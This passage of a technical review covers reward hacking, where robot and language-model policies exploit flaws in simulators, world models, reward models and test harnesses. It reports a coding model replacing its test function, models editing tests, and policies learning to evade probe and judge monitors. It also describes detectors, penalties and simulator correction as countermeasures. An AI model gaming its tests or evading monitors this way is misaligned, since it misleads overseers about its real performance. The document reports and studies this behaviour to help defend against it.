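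In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 had a flaw that fooled the judge. If a predictor without such updates catches 90% of these, one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that both models miss, and a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding one. Without the predictor, a search through 1,000 had the same chance. The predictor therefore allows a search ten times as long at the same risk, but a long enough search will still find a flaw it misses.

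### Discounting success in a world model

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a world model that predicts video. The policy receives camera images and a written instruction, and it outputs a chunk of eight movements. The world model generates the eight frames that should follow, and a reward model uses them to judge whether the robot has completed its task. In long imagined runs, the video often departs from what would really happen, an error the researchers call hallucination. The policy can then earn rewards for tasks it completes only in the video.

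To train a detector, Chen and colleagues had the world model generate video for recorded movements and compared it with the real footage. They averaged four measures, covering visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality, into a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The detector learned to predict this score without seeing the real footage. During policy training, its prediction $H$ reduces the reward $R$ for a chunk:

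$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

The detector was fairly accurate. On 50 clips labelled by people, it had a 94% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hallucinated clip higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Image quality alone did worse than guessing, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate an accurate prediction.

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks, served as ground truth for most of the experiments. Success rates after 200 training steps, in per cent, were:

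| Policy | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 61.5 | 48.2 | 36.3 | 48.7 |
| Trained without the discount | 69.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the discount, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 77.2 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |

Most of the improvement over the starting policy came from training in the world model, even without the discount. The discount added nearly three points on average, mainly from the spatial tasks, but slightly reduced success on the goal tasks. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 lifted success on the goal tasks to 66.2%, above the result without the discount. But the researchers found this setting by comparing success rates on LIBERO. Choosing $\alpha$ this way on a real robot would require the kind of testing that a world model is supposed to avoid.

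A discount of 0.3 is also mild. A success that the world model entirely invented still earns 0.7, while a failure earns nothing. An invented success is therefore worth less than a well-predicted one, but still more than a failure. This may be why the goal tasks, where Chen and colleagues report more severe hallucination, needed a stronger penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tested the policies on a G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. It succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with the discount, 29 without it and 27 before any training in the world model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though the order is encouraging. The researchers kept the detector and world model fixed during policy training and acknowledge that training them separately may limit how well the system adapts.

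### Penalising exploits or dropping them

Coding tasks make detectors easier to study because researchers can check exactly which solutions are exploits. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems. The function run_tests() checked each solution, but a flaw in the set-up let the policy replace that function with its own. The policy almost never tried this before training, but after training without countermeasures, it exploited the flaw in 79% of its answers.

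The benchmark compared two ways of using a detector. A penalty lowers a flagged answer's reward by the amount a correct solution receives. This can push an exploit's score below the average for its group of answers, which makes the exploit rarer. Screening drops flagged answers, so training neither discourages nor encourages them, and any exploit the detector misses still receives full reward.

With a perfect detector, penalties and screening both worked. The policy exploited the flaw in about 0% of answers after training with penalties and 0.9% after screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Exploits rose slowly under screening, which is surprising because no successful exploit contributed to training. The detector did not flag answers that tried to replace the test function but failed, or that replaced it and were also correct. These attempts became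 more common, and successful exploits increased with them.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* that the same distinction matters when training a detector. They labelled 173,561 attempts at programming problems by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, recording separately whether the model took a shortcut, such as editing the tests, and whether the shortcut worked. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts were poor at recognising shortcuts in general. Given one answer with a shortcut and one without, they scored the one with the shortcut higher 13% to 65% of the time, depending on the detector. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 94% of the time.

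*Steering RL Training* found that, with imperfect detectors of equal accuracy, penalties prevented exploits better, but screening left the policy about two percentage points better at solving problems. Exploits took over in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Penalties based on a language-model judge with many false alarms still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs that used this judge failed.

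False alarms do damage under both penalties and screening. Penalizing an honest answer discourages any good code it contains. Screening discards the answer, which leaves fewer examples to learn from and gives each missed exploit more influence. In one run, the detector eventually dropped more than half the answers, and exploits then took over. Each setting had only three runs, so these comparisons are a rough guide.

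Some exploits are easy to detect exactly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating always involved changing a file, so a program could catch it by comparing the files before and after, without needing the right answer. Learning where the judge was wrong was therefore easier than learning a better judge. Penalties based on such a detector suppressed cheating and preserved performance on the real task. Removing examples of cheating from the data used to prepare the policy did the same.

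### How large the penalty must be

The penalty has to make honest work pay better than exploiting. Let $c$ be the reward for a correct answer and $q$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. Suppose the detector flags a share $r$ of exploits and $f$ of honest answers, and that its errors are random. If an exploit always passes the tests, it earns $c - rP$ on average under a penalty $P$, and an honest attempt earns $qc - fP$. Honest work therefore pays better when

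$$P > \frac{(1-q)\,c}{r-f}$$

A harder task (a smaller $q$) or a less discriminating detector (a smaller $r-f$) requires a larger penalty. The formula implies that even with a perfect detector, a penalty of half the reward for a correct answer would fail on problems the policy solves 20% of the time.

With the rewards from the programming benchmark (3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs) and a penalty of 3, the averages for a policy that solves 35% of problems honestly are:

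| Detector accuracy | Average reward for exploiting | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |

With a 90% accurate detector, honest work still gets more reward than exploitation. But if the policy solves only 20% of problems, as it did before training, both get a reward of 0.8. This may help explain why one of the three penalty runs with such a detector ended in widespread exploitation.

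Jiang and colleagues tested penalties of different sizes. They gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted the detector's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight. The results below come from 16 runs per setting, in per cent:

| Penalty weight | Share of passing answers that cheated | Share of all attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
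| 1 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

If honest attempts pass 27% of the time and the detector is perfect, the minimum weight under the formula is 0.73. A weight of 0.5 was indeed almost useless. A weight of 1 worked partially at first, and in six longer runs cheating eventually fell to zero. But an honest pass doesn't guarantee a correct program. Across the strong-penalty settings, only 16 to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed a separate set of hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. The policy was instructed to pass the tests by any means necessary, so these cheating rates are probably higher than ordinary instructions would produce.

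Penalties can also be too strong. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended their benchmark to ten runs per setting. When the penalty grew with the detector's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Li and colleagues' robot similarly stood still when the penalty on disagreement was too large.

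### Detectors with predictable errors

The formula assumes random errors, but real detectors make systematic ones. To compare the two, Wong and colleagues created detectors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels, so that the policy had no pattern to learn. They also tested a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. In most runs, policies penalized by the judge or the probe still learned to exploit the flaw. Detectors with random errors that were 70 or 90% accurate did as well or better, even when the real detectors had been more accurate before training.

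A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work once a policy trained against it. Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones held up better during training. After training, the policy solved 19.4% of problems with the best of these judges and 12.7% with the weakest. In another task, writing short biographies, a probe detected 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy changed.

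Training the detector on the exploit helped. Wong and colleagues let three runs exploit the flaw freely, trained a probe on the results, and repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in exploitation. The probe also suppressed exploits in seven new runs, but in those runs the policy's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. The transferability approach deals with such changes by testing new candidates throughout evolution. A counterpart for language models is to have another model write new penalties as exploits appear.

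One way to notice that a detector has stopped working is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only as a check. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to get past a detector based on word frequencies, and cheating returned to 46% of passing answers. A second detector, which read the policy's internal activity and was not used in training, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

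The check worked because the two detectors relied on different evidence. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language-model judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

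## Limiting what the policy can do

An engineer who cannot detect every exploit can restrict the policy, either by allowing it fewer kinds of behaviour or by optimising it less. A restricted policy exploits fewer of the judge's errors, whether or not anyone has identified them. It also misses some good behaviour, so the judge will usually give it a lower score.

The earlier example of a judge with one rare flaw shows the trade-off. Without any restriction on candidates, the winner among 1,000 had an average judged score of 8.3 and a true value of 1.0. Suppose a rule excludes every candidate that exploits the flaw but makes the others more alike, cutting the standard deviation of their true values from 1 to 0.7. The winner among 1,000 then has a lower judged score, 4.0, but a higher true value, 1.3. If the rule cut the standard deviation below about 0.6, the winner's true value would be lower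 than without the rule.

Statisticians know a similar exchange as the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose we fit a model to many different samples of data and use each fitted model to predict the same quantity $f$. If $\hat f$ is the prediction, its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f] - f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f)$$

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains in the average prediction. The second is the variance, or how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. A rigid model tends to have high bias because it cannot match the true relationship closely, while a flexible one tends to have high variance because it also fits the random quirks of its sample.

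Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues apply this reasoning to robot controllers in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (2016), treating the simulator as the sample. A flexible controller can fit features of the simulator that the real world lacks. The analogy is limited because a larger sample brings a model closer to the truth, whereas more runs in the same simulator only repeat its errors.

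### Ready-made behaviours against neural networks

IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, has tested this idea on swarms of real robots. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that builds controllers from 12 hand-written modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, and move towards or away from light or neighbouring robots. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as black floor under the robot or a certain number of neighbours nearby. An optimisation algorithm joins the modules into a state machine of up to four states, each with up to four outgoing transitions, and tunes their parameters. One such controller might move towards its neighbours until it reaches black floor, stop there, and set off again either at random or when the floor turns grey.

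The rival method, EvoStick, evolves a neural network with 50 parameters that connects 24 inputs directly to the speeds of the two wheels. A full state machine requires 36 choices of behaviour, condition and destination, plus its parameters, so the two methods have a similar number of things to adjust. The state machine is more limited in what it can do because it can only combine reactions that a person has written, while EvoStick can change how each wheel responds to every sensor.

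Francesca and colleagues compared the methods on gathering and foraging, using e-pucks, two-wheeled robots seven centimetres across. The state machines did better on both tasks. To check whether the optimisation algorithm explained this, they also trained networks with the state machines' algorithm, and these networks never did better than EvoStick's. Birattari and colleagues report that, in this and later work at IRIDIA, the more limited controllers scored lower in simulation but higher in reality.

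*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) added human designers to the comparison. Five doctoral researchers, who did not know which methods were under test, each defined a task for 20 e-pucks. The tasks were to gather in a shelter, gather on a black circle, form a large connected network, spread out while avoiding black areas, and cover a square and the edge of a circle. The researchers then wrote controllers for one another's tasks, once with complete freedom and once with only the 12 modules. They had four hours for each controller and could test it only in simulation.

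Over the five tasks on real robots, the restricted human designers did best, followed by the automatically designed state machines. EvoStick and the unrestricted human designers did significantly worse than both. The researchers had expected the restriction to hurt the designers' results. But a programmer who keeps revising a controller until it works in simulation is also optimising against the simulator, and the controller can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

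EvoStick failed completely in four of its ten real runs on the square and circle, but it beat the state machines at forming a large network. Each method supplied only one controller per task, so a lucky or unlucky design could affect all ten runs.

The researchers then replaced the state machines' optimisation algorithm with a stronger one and named the result Chocolate. It outperformed both the original method and the restricted humans on the real robots. Stronger optimisation can therefore improve real performance when the policy has few ways to exploit the judge.

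### Nine neural methods and a random walk

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested whether more advanced neural methods would close the gap. They compared Chocolate with nine methods for evolving networks, including EvoStick and some that also evolve the network's structure, and used a randomly wandering controller as a baseline. The swarm of 20 e-pucks had five missions: gathering on one of two black areas, returning home, foraging, sheltering, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each design method produced ten controllers per mission and could use 200,000 simulated runs for each controller.

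In simulation, all nine neural methods clearly beat the random walk, and some did better than Chocolate. On the real robots, they were at best marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate. The differences between the neural methods, small even in simulation, disappeared. Chocolate's performance also fell, but much less. All the methods used noise in the simulator and random starting conditions, so these standard precautions were not enough for the networks.

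The real robots tended to get stuck in clusters, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator modelled friction poorly, since simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls. This resembles the wall-sliding exploit in robot navigation described at the beginning.

The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that optimisation caused the networks' failure. Their interpretation is plausible, but a random walk makes little use of the sensors, so it tests less of the simulator than foraging does.

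These experiments also don't separate the effect of giving the controller less freedom from the effect of giving it good modules. The modules contain people's knowledge of how to control an e-puck, and all the behaviours except stopping include obstacle avoidance. Twelve badly written modules would restrict a controller just as much, but there is no reason to expect it to work as well.

Networks can also transfer well without such modules. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) evolved networks for up to ten small boats, using one of the algorithms that later failed on the e-pucks. Their simulator left out fluid dynamics but included noise, varying motor speeds and water currents. The boats moved to a target, spread out, clustered and monitored an area of open water about as well as in simulation.

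The difference may lie in what the controllers had to handle. The boats' software turned satellite positions into distances and directions before passing them to the network, which set only forward speed and turning. The tasks also did not depend on friction against walls or other robots. A simple interface can keep a policy away from the parts of the world that a simulator models badly, even if the policy is a flexible network.

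### Stopping early

Stopping optimisation earlier is a simpler restriction. Birattari and colleagues ran EvoStick 30 times on a gathering task and saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. They tested each network once in simulation and once on 20 real e-pucks, scoring it by the share of robots that ended on the more popular of two black circles. Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the real robots, and both changes were statistically significant. The researchers call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting.

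Given this result, some of Chocolate's advantage over EvoStick may come from training the networks for too long. Each EvoStick generation uses 1,000 simulated runs, so a budget of 200,000 allows about 200 generations. In the gathering experiment, that is well past generation 64, which performed best in reality of the four stages tested. Birattari and colleagues tested only one task, and the best stopping point could differ on others.

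Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found a similar decline inside a learned world model. They recorded 30 hours of a robot arm handling objects largely without supervision, and used the recordings to train a model to predict video from the arm's movements. The model judged ordinary policies well. Across 18 of them, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

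The researchers then used the model to improve policies that had learned tasks from ten or fewer human demonstrations. They kept each original policy fixed and trained only a small network that chose the noise from which the policy generated its movements. This limited the arm to movements the original policy could already generate. Real-world success rates rose by up to 65% on two tasks.

Training for longer could reverse the gains. Small errors in predicted depth or contact changed which movements counted as successful, and prolonged training fitted the policy to those errors. The problem was worse in a world model trained only on human demonstrations, which contained few failures. That model often showed the arm succeeding when the real arm would have failed, and training inside it made the policy succeed less often in reality. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when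 to stop training, keeping the policy close to the original, or both.

Some policies exploited the weaker world models but still worked well on the real arm. Yin and colleagues suggest that these policies had also learned something useful, and that their exploits applied to imagined situations that never arose in reality.

Real trials can show when to stop training, but a small number of trials detects only large declines. Yin and colleagues tested each saved policy 20 times. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such policies is 16 points. A real decline of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

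### Staying close to a starting model

Language models usually train under a penalty on their distance from a starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ the judge's score, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

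$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose one response in 1,000 from the starting model is an exploit that scores 1, while the rest score 0. Under the best policy, the exploit makes up 0.7% of responses if $\beta$ is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.2 and 96% if it is 0.1.

A KL penalty treats a rare, excellent answer the same way as a rare exploit, so it restrains all change, not just exploits. In Gao and colleagues' formulas for overoptimisation, true quality depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If that holds, the penalty can only set where the policy stops on the curve of quality against distance.

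The strength of the penalty also bears on how to combine several judges. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward as uncertain and derive a pessimistic replacement for it:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}$$

With a very large $\beta$ this is the judges' mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes their minimum. The approximation is the mean minus a deduction for disagreement. In the earlier invented example, three judges gave an exploit scores of 10, 2 and 2. The exploit's effective reward is 4.0 when $\beta$ is 10 and 2.4 when $\beta$ is 1. The less the penalty restrains a policy, the more its reward should fall when the judges disagree.

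### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

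Suppose a policy copies the starting model most of the time but, with probability $p$, gives a response that scores above some high threshold $t$. The starting model gives such a response with probability $q$. The policy gains about $pt$ in reward, and for small $p$, its KL divergence from the starting model is about $p\log(p/q)$. How much reward it can gain for a given KL divergence therefore depends on how quickly $q$ shrinks as $t$ grows.

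If the tail is heavy, with $q = 1/t^3$, a policy that scores above a million once in every 1,000 responses gains at least 1,000 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 0.03. Quality barely changes, since the other 999 responses are the same as before. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 responses has a divergence of 5.9. If instead $q = e^{-t}$, the same gain of 1,000 points requires a divergence of about 1,000, so with $\beta = 1$ the penalty cancels the gain.

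Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed errors, the best policy eventually becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. But quality can fall along the way, as it did with the light-tailed errors in the rare-flaw example.

Training may also fail to find the policies that the heavy-tail result shows can exist. In the example, a response scoring above a million has a probability of one in $10^{18}$, so random sampling would practically never produce it. Training would have to approach it through a series of less extreme responses. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot make enormous errors, though a common exploit can still come to dominate the policy's responses if $\beta$ is too small.

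When Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in reward models, they found results consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a less comfortable case, in which an attack on the reward model creates heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, it usually rose and levelled off. In its standard form, this divergence is

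$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

and it approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With larger values of $\alpha$, it reacts much more strongly when a policy makes a very rare response more common. For the policy that seeks a score above a million, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raises the divergence from 0.03 to about 28. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, so it does not show how often ordinary training would meet the problem.

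*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests the KL penalty in more ordinary conditions. Training without restriction usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. The KL penalty worked "decently well", but gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients during training, generally worked better, most clearly with weaker reward models. In one experiment, a small language model learned school arithmetic with an additional reward for correct formatting. Without a restriction, it concentrated too much on formatting, and its accuracy suffered.

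### Does a limit give up real improvement?

A limit can exclude good policies along with exploits. Chocolate's 12 modules, for example, were poorly suited to arranging robots in space. *AutoMoDe-Mate* describes a method specialised for such tasks. The method significantly outperformed Chocolate over three missions in experiments that included 20 real e-pucks, and it also outperformed a method that evolved neural networks. For these tasks, a different set of limits worked better than either keeping Chocolate's limits or removing them.

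*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) raises a similar objection to the usual KL penalty, which compares the policy with the starting model token by token and so can penalize harmless changes in wording. The paper proposes comparing the distributions of responses in a compressed representation learned by the reward model, which leaves the policy more freedom. How well this works depends on whether that representation separates exploits from harmless changes.

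Limiting a policy loses nothing when the improvement it prevents would have existed only under the judge. This was the case for EvoStick's gains in simulation after generation 64, and for most of what the nine neural methods gained over a random walk. The limit does lose something when the policy would still have improved in reality.

Whether limiting the search helps depends on the judge. In the rare-flaw example, limiting the search to 100 candidates instead of 10,000 raises the winner's true value from 1.1 to 1.6, but if the judge has no flaw, the same limit lowers it from 2.7 to 1.8. The judged score rises with a longer search in both cases, so the engineer needs ground truth to know whether the limit is helping.

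A better judge therefore justifies a looser limit. The gradient regularisation experiments weakly support this. They also tested a KL penalty that resets the reference model during training, letting the policy move further from where it began. This version did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the strongest reward model, but significantly worse with weaker ones. In joint training, a limit chosen for the first judge may become unnecessarily strict as the judge improves.

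## Correcting simulators with data from the real robot

Limiting a policy doesn't correct the errors in the simulator that judges it. An engineer can correct them by running the current policy on the real robot, comparing the result with the simulator's prediction, adjusting the simulator to fit, and training the policy again. Evolutionary roboticists were doing this by the early 2000s, which makes it the oldest form of joint training discussed here. Mouret and colleagues later objected that a few trials are unlikely to provide enough data to simulate the mechanics of a walking robot. The number of trials needed depends on how much of the simulator must be fitted to data and on which trials the engineer runs.

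### Letting trials choose between simulators

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, set out a general method that they call the estimation-exploration algorithm. It evolves two populations. One contains candidate models of some system whose workings are hidden, and for a robot these are candidate simulators. The other contains tests to run on that system, and for a robot these are controllers. The algorithm repeats four steps:

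1. Run a test on the real system and record what happens. The first test can be random.
2. Evolve models that reproduce the results of all the tests so far.
3. Evolve new tests, favouring those on which the best models disagree most.
4. Pick the test with the most disagreement and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when a model is accurate enough, when the system does what the engineer wants, or when the budget runs out. It fails if no model can explain the data. In a simple form, the two kinds of fitness are

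$$E(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|y_i - m(x_i)\big|, \qquad D(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[m(x)\big]$$

Here $m(x_i)$ is the result model $m$ predicts for test $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the actual result. Evolution searches for models with a small error $E$ and for an untried test $x$ with a large disagreement $D$.

Suppose three simulators fit every trial so far, and all three predict that gait X will carry the robot one metre. A trial of X could not help the engineer choose between them, because they would all be right or all be wrong. For gait Y, they predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 metres. At least two of these predictions must be wrong, so a trial of Y shows which simulator to keep. A trial of X could still reveal an error that all three share, but Bongard and Lipson point out that this becomes less likely as the simulators improve.

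They compared these tests with random ones on 30 small abstract machines, each of which accepts some strings of symbols and rejects the rest. For 21 of the machines, choosing tests by disagreement produced a perfect model after fewer tests. For the other nine, it made no significant difference. Some machines accepted almost every string or rejected almost every string, so random strings rarely produced the less common result. The chosen strings produced it much more often.

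Populations that evolve against each other may both keep improving by each other's standards without actually getting better, or they may lose old abilities and rediscover them in an endless cycle. Bongard and Lipson argue that the real system prevents both problems, because every model has to fit every past result, and those results don't change when the populations do. This argument assumes that the system itself stays the same. A test may still be so hard that all the models fail it equally badly, in which case selection can't favor any of them. In later work, Bongard and Lipson set such tests aside until the models had improved.

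### Twenty trials instead of 600

Bongard and Lipson then applied the method to a four-legged robot, although the "real" target robot was a second simulation. It differed from the first in the masses of its nine body parts and the time lags of its eight sensors, so a candidate simulator was a list of 17 numbers. In each round, they evolved a controller in the best simulator so far, ran it once on the target robot, and evolved the simulators to match the target's sensor readings. They compared smoothed readings because the signals from two slightly different legged machines quickly fall out of sync.

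Bongard and Lipson tested whichever controller walked furthest in the current simulator on the target robot, so controllers that the simulator overrated were likely to get a trial. They did not choose these trials by disagreement, and they relied on fresh random starts to produce a variety of gaits.

In the first trial, the target covered half the predicted distance on average over 50 runs of the experiment. After about five trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant. After 20 trials, the target walked as far as it did with controllers evolved directly on it over 600 trials.

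The corrected simulators were still wrong about most of the masses, but they got nearly all the time lags right, which was enough for the controllers to transfer. In one run that Bongard and Lipson examined, the predicted distance fell as the simulator improved, probably because the simulated robot had taken on the target's extra weight. Meanwhile, the target went from making no real progress to covering about 6.5 metres. When the model judging a policy is changing, a drop in score doesn't mean the policy has got worse.

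This problem was easier than most because the 17 numbers covered every difference between the two robots. A second experiment partly removed this advantage. The target robot faced one of 13 kinds of damage or other change, such as a broken leg, a failed sensor or tilted ground, and the algorithm had ten trials to diagnose the problem and work around it. Walking improved significantly in ten of the 13 cases, including one that none of the available simulators could represent exactly. When the target had lost a lower leg, it travelled about twice as far after the algorithm's ten trials as it did after about 1,500 trials of direct evolution.

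### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson applied the method to a physical robot with four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot started with no information about how its parts were connected. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and evolved 15 candidate models of its body. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement, and evolved the models again. The process took 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulated ones.

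The researchers repeated this 30 times and compared it with two methods that used 16 random movements. Choosing movements by disagreement was more likely to produce a model with the right arrangement of parts, and the final models were more accurate on average. One of the random methods updated its models after every movement, but it did no better than the one that updated them only after all 16. So the advantage came from the choice of movements, not from frequent updating.

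The team evolved 30 walking gaits in one model from the 30 experiments. The real robot clearly tended to move forward with these gaits, but not with 30 random behaviours, though the distances did not match the predictions exactly. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait that still moved it forward.

The walking result drew on 480 real movements, more than the figure of 16 suggests, because the team ran 30 experiments and chose the model from the one whose candidates agreed most closely at the end. The robot could have made this choice itself, since it can measure how closely its own models agree. But agreement was only a moderate guide to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between disagreement and error.

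Limiting physical trials mattered for the intended use. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover cannot make hundreds of thousands of attempts to recover from an injury, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar (2007) also combined simulation with real trials, in a method called Back to Reality. They had developed it with four-legged football-playing robots, for skills such as kicking. The method compares a controller's fitness in the simulator with its fitness on the robot, and adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference.

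Fitness is easy to measure, since it requires only the distance of a kick and not a full record of the sensors. But with a single number per trial, it is harder to tell what is wrong with the simulator. If its motors are too strong and its ball is too heavy, it could predict the right distance for one kick and the wrong distance for the next. Separating the two errors would take several different kicks.

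### A box that jumped into the hand

World models raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have no short list of masses and time lags to correct. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The 1.4-billion-parameter model predicts what the robot's camera will see. It learned from 16.5 hours of varied, unstructured movement on the real robot. A reward model trained on human labels scored each predicted frame.

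Policies trained in this world learned to get the box without grasping it. One moved its hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grip. Another kept its hand at a distance, and the box slid towards it.

Amigo and colleagues ran these exploiting policies on the real robot, where no such thing could happen, and recorded the results. They then retrained the world model on the original recordings plus all the new ones, fitted a new reward model, and trained policies again. They did this seven times:

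| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of data added | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The additions came to 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final 20.9. The team also had an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset move around inside the world model to look for places where it behaved wrongly, and then collected real data for those places.

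The final policy, which learned entirely inside a world model, grasped and lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. This is a strong result, although with only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A policy trained to imitate 231 human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10.

No comparison isolates the effect of the patching. The evidence for it is a set of before-and-after pictures, in which the box no longer moves by itself in the corrected world model. Amigo and colleagues do not give a success rate for policies trained in the uncorrected model. Even that figure would not separate the effect of the patching from the effect of the corrected model's extra data. A fairer control would be a world model given 4.4 extra hours of ordinary movement data.

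PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials, although it trained with the same world model and reward model as the successful method. Correcting the judge is therefore not enough to produce a good policy. PPO also improved more slowly inside the world model, so its failure isn't evidence that it found new exploits. The successful method gets more information from each imagined run by using a second, smaller model to calculate how a slight change in each movement would affect the reward. The smaller model stays up to date with the policy by training on the large model's predictions while the policy learns, but only the large model gets new information from the robot.

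Correcting the predicted movements also leaves errors in the reward. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal. The reward model gave 1 point to frames that looked like part of the task and 10 to frames with the cube in the goal. With short training episodes, PPO learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting 1-point rewards. The world model may have predicted these movements correctly, in which case more recordings would not have helped. With longer episodes, PPO stopped doing this, and the policy then scored in 40% of real trials, compared with 90% for the method that succeeded on the humanoid.

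### Separating the effect of new data

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, but only in simulation. It trained policies for robot arms inside a world model that predicts video. As in *HaWMPO*, some successes happened only in the predicted video.

*WoVR* has three defences. The first is a more stable video model, which always takes the opening frame of a run as input so that the scene does not drift. The second is to start some imagined runs from recorded frames close to the point where the policy usually fails. Errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, so a short run from a real frame accumulates less error. The third is co-evolution, in which the engineer records the policy in the real environment after it has trained for a while and uses the recordings to refine the world model.

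On real arms, the results were impressive. Each arm had three tasks with 30 trials per task:

| Policy | Franka Panda | AgileX Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in a world model | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Trained with an earlier world-model method | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Trained with *WoVR* | 80.0% | 28.9% |

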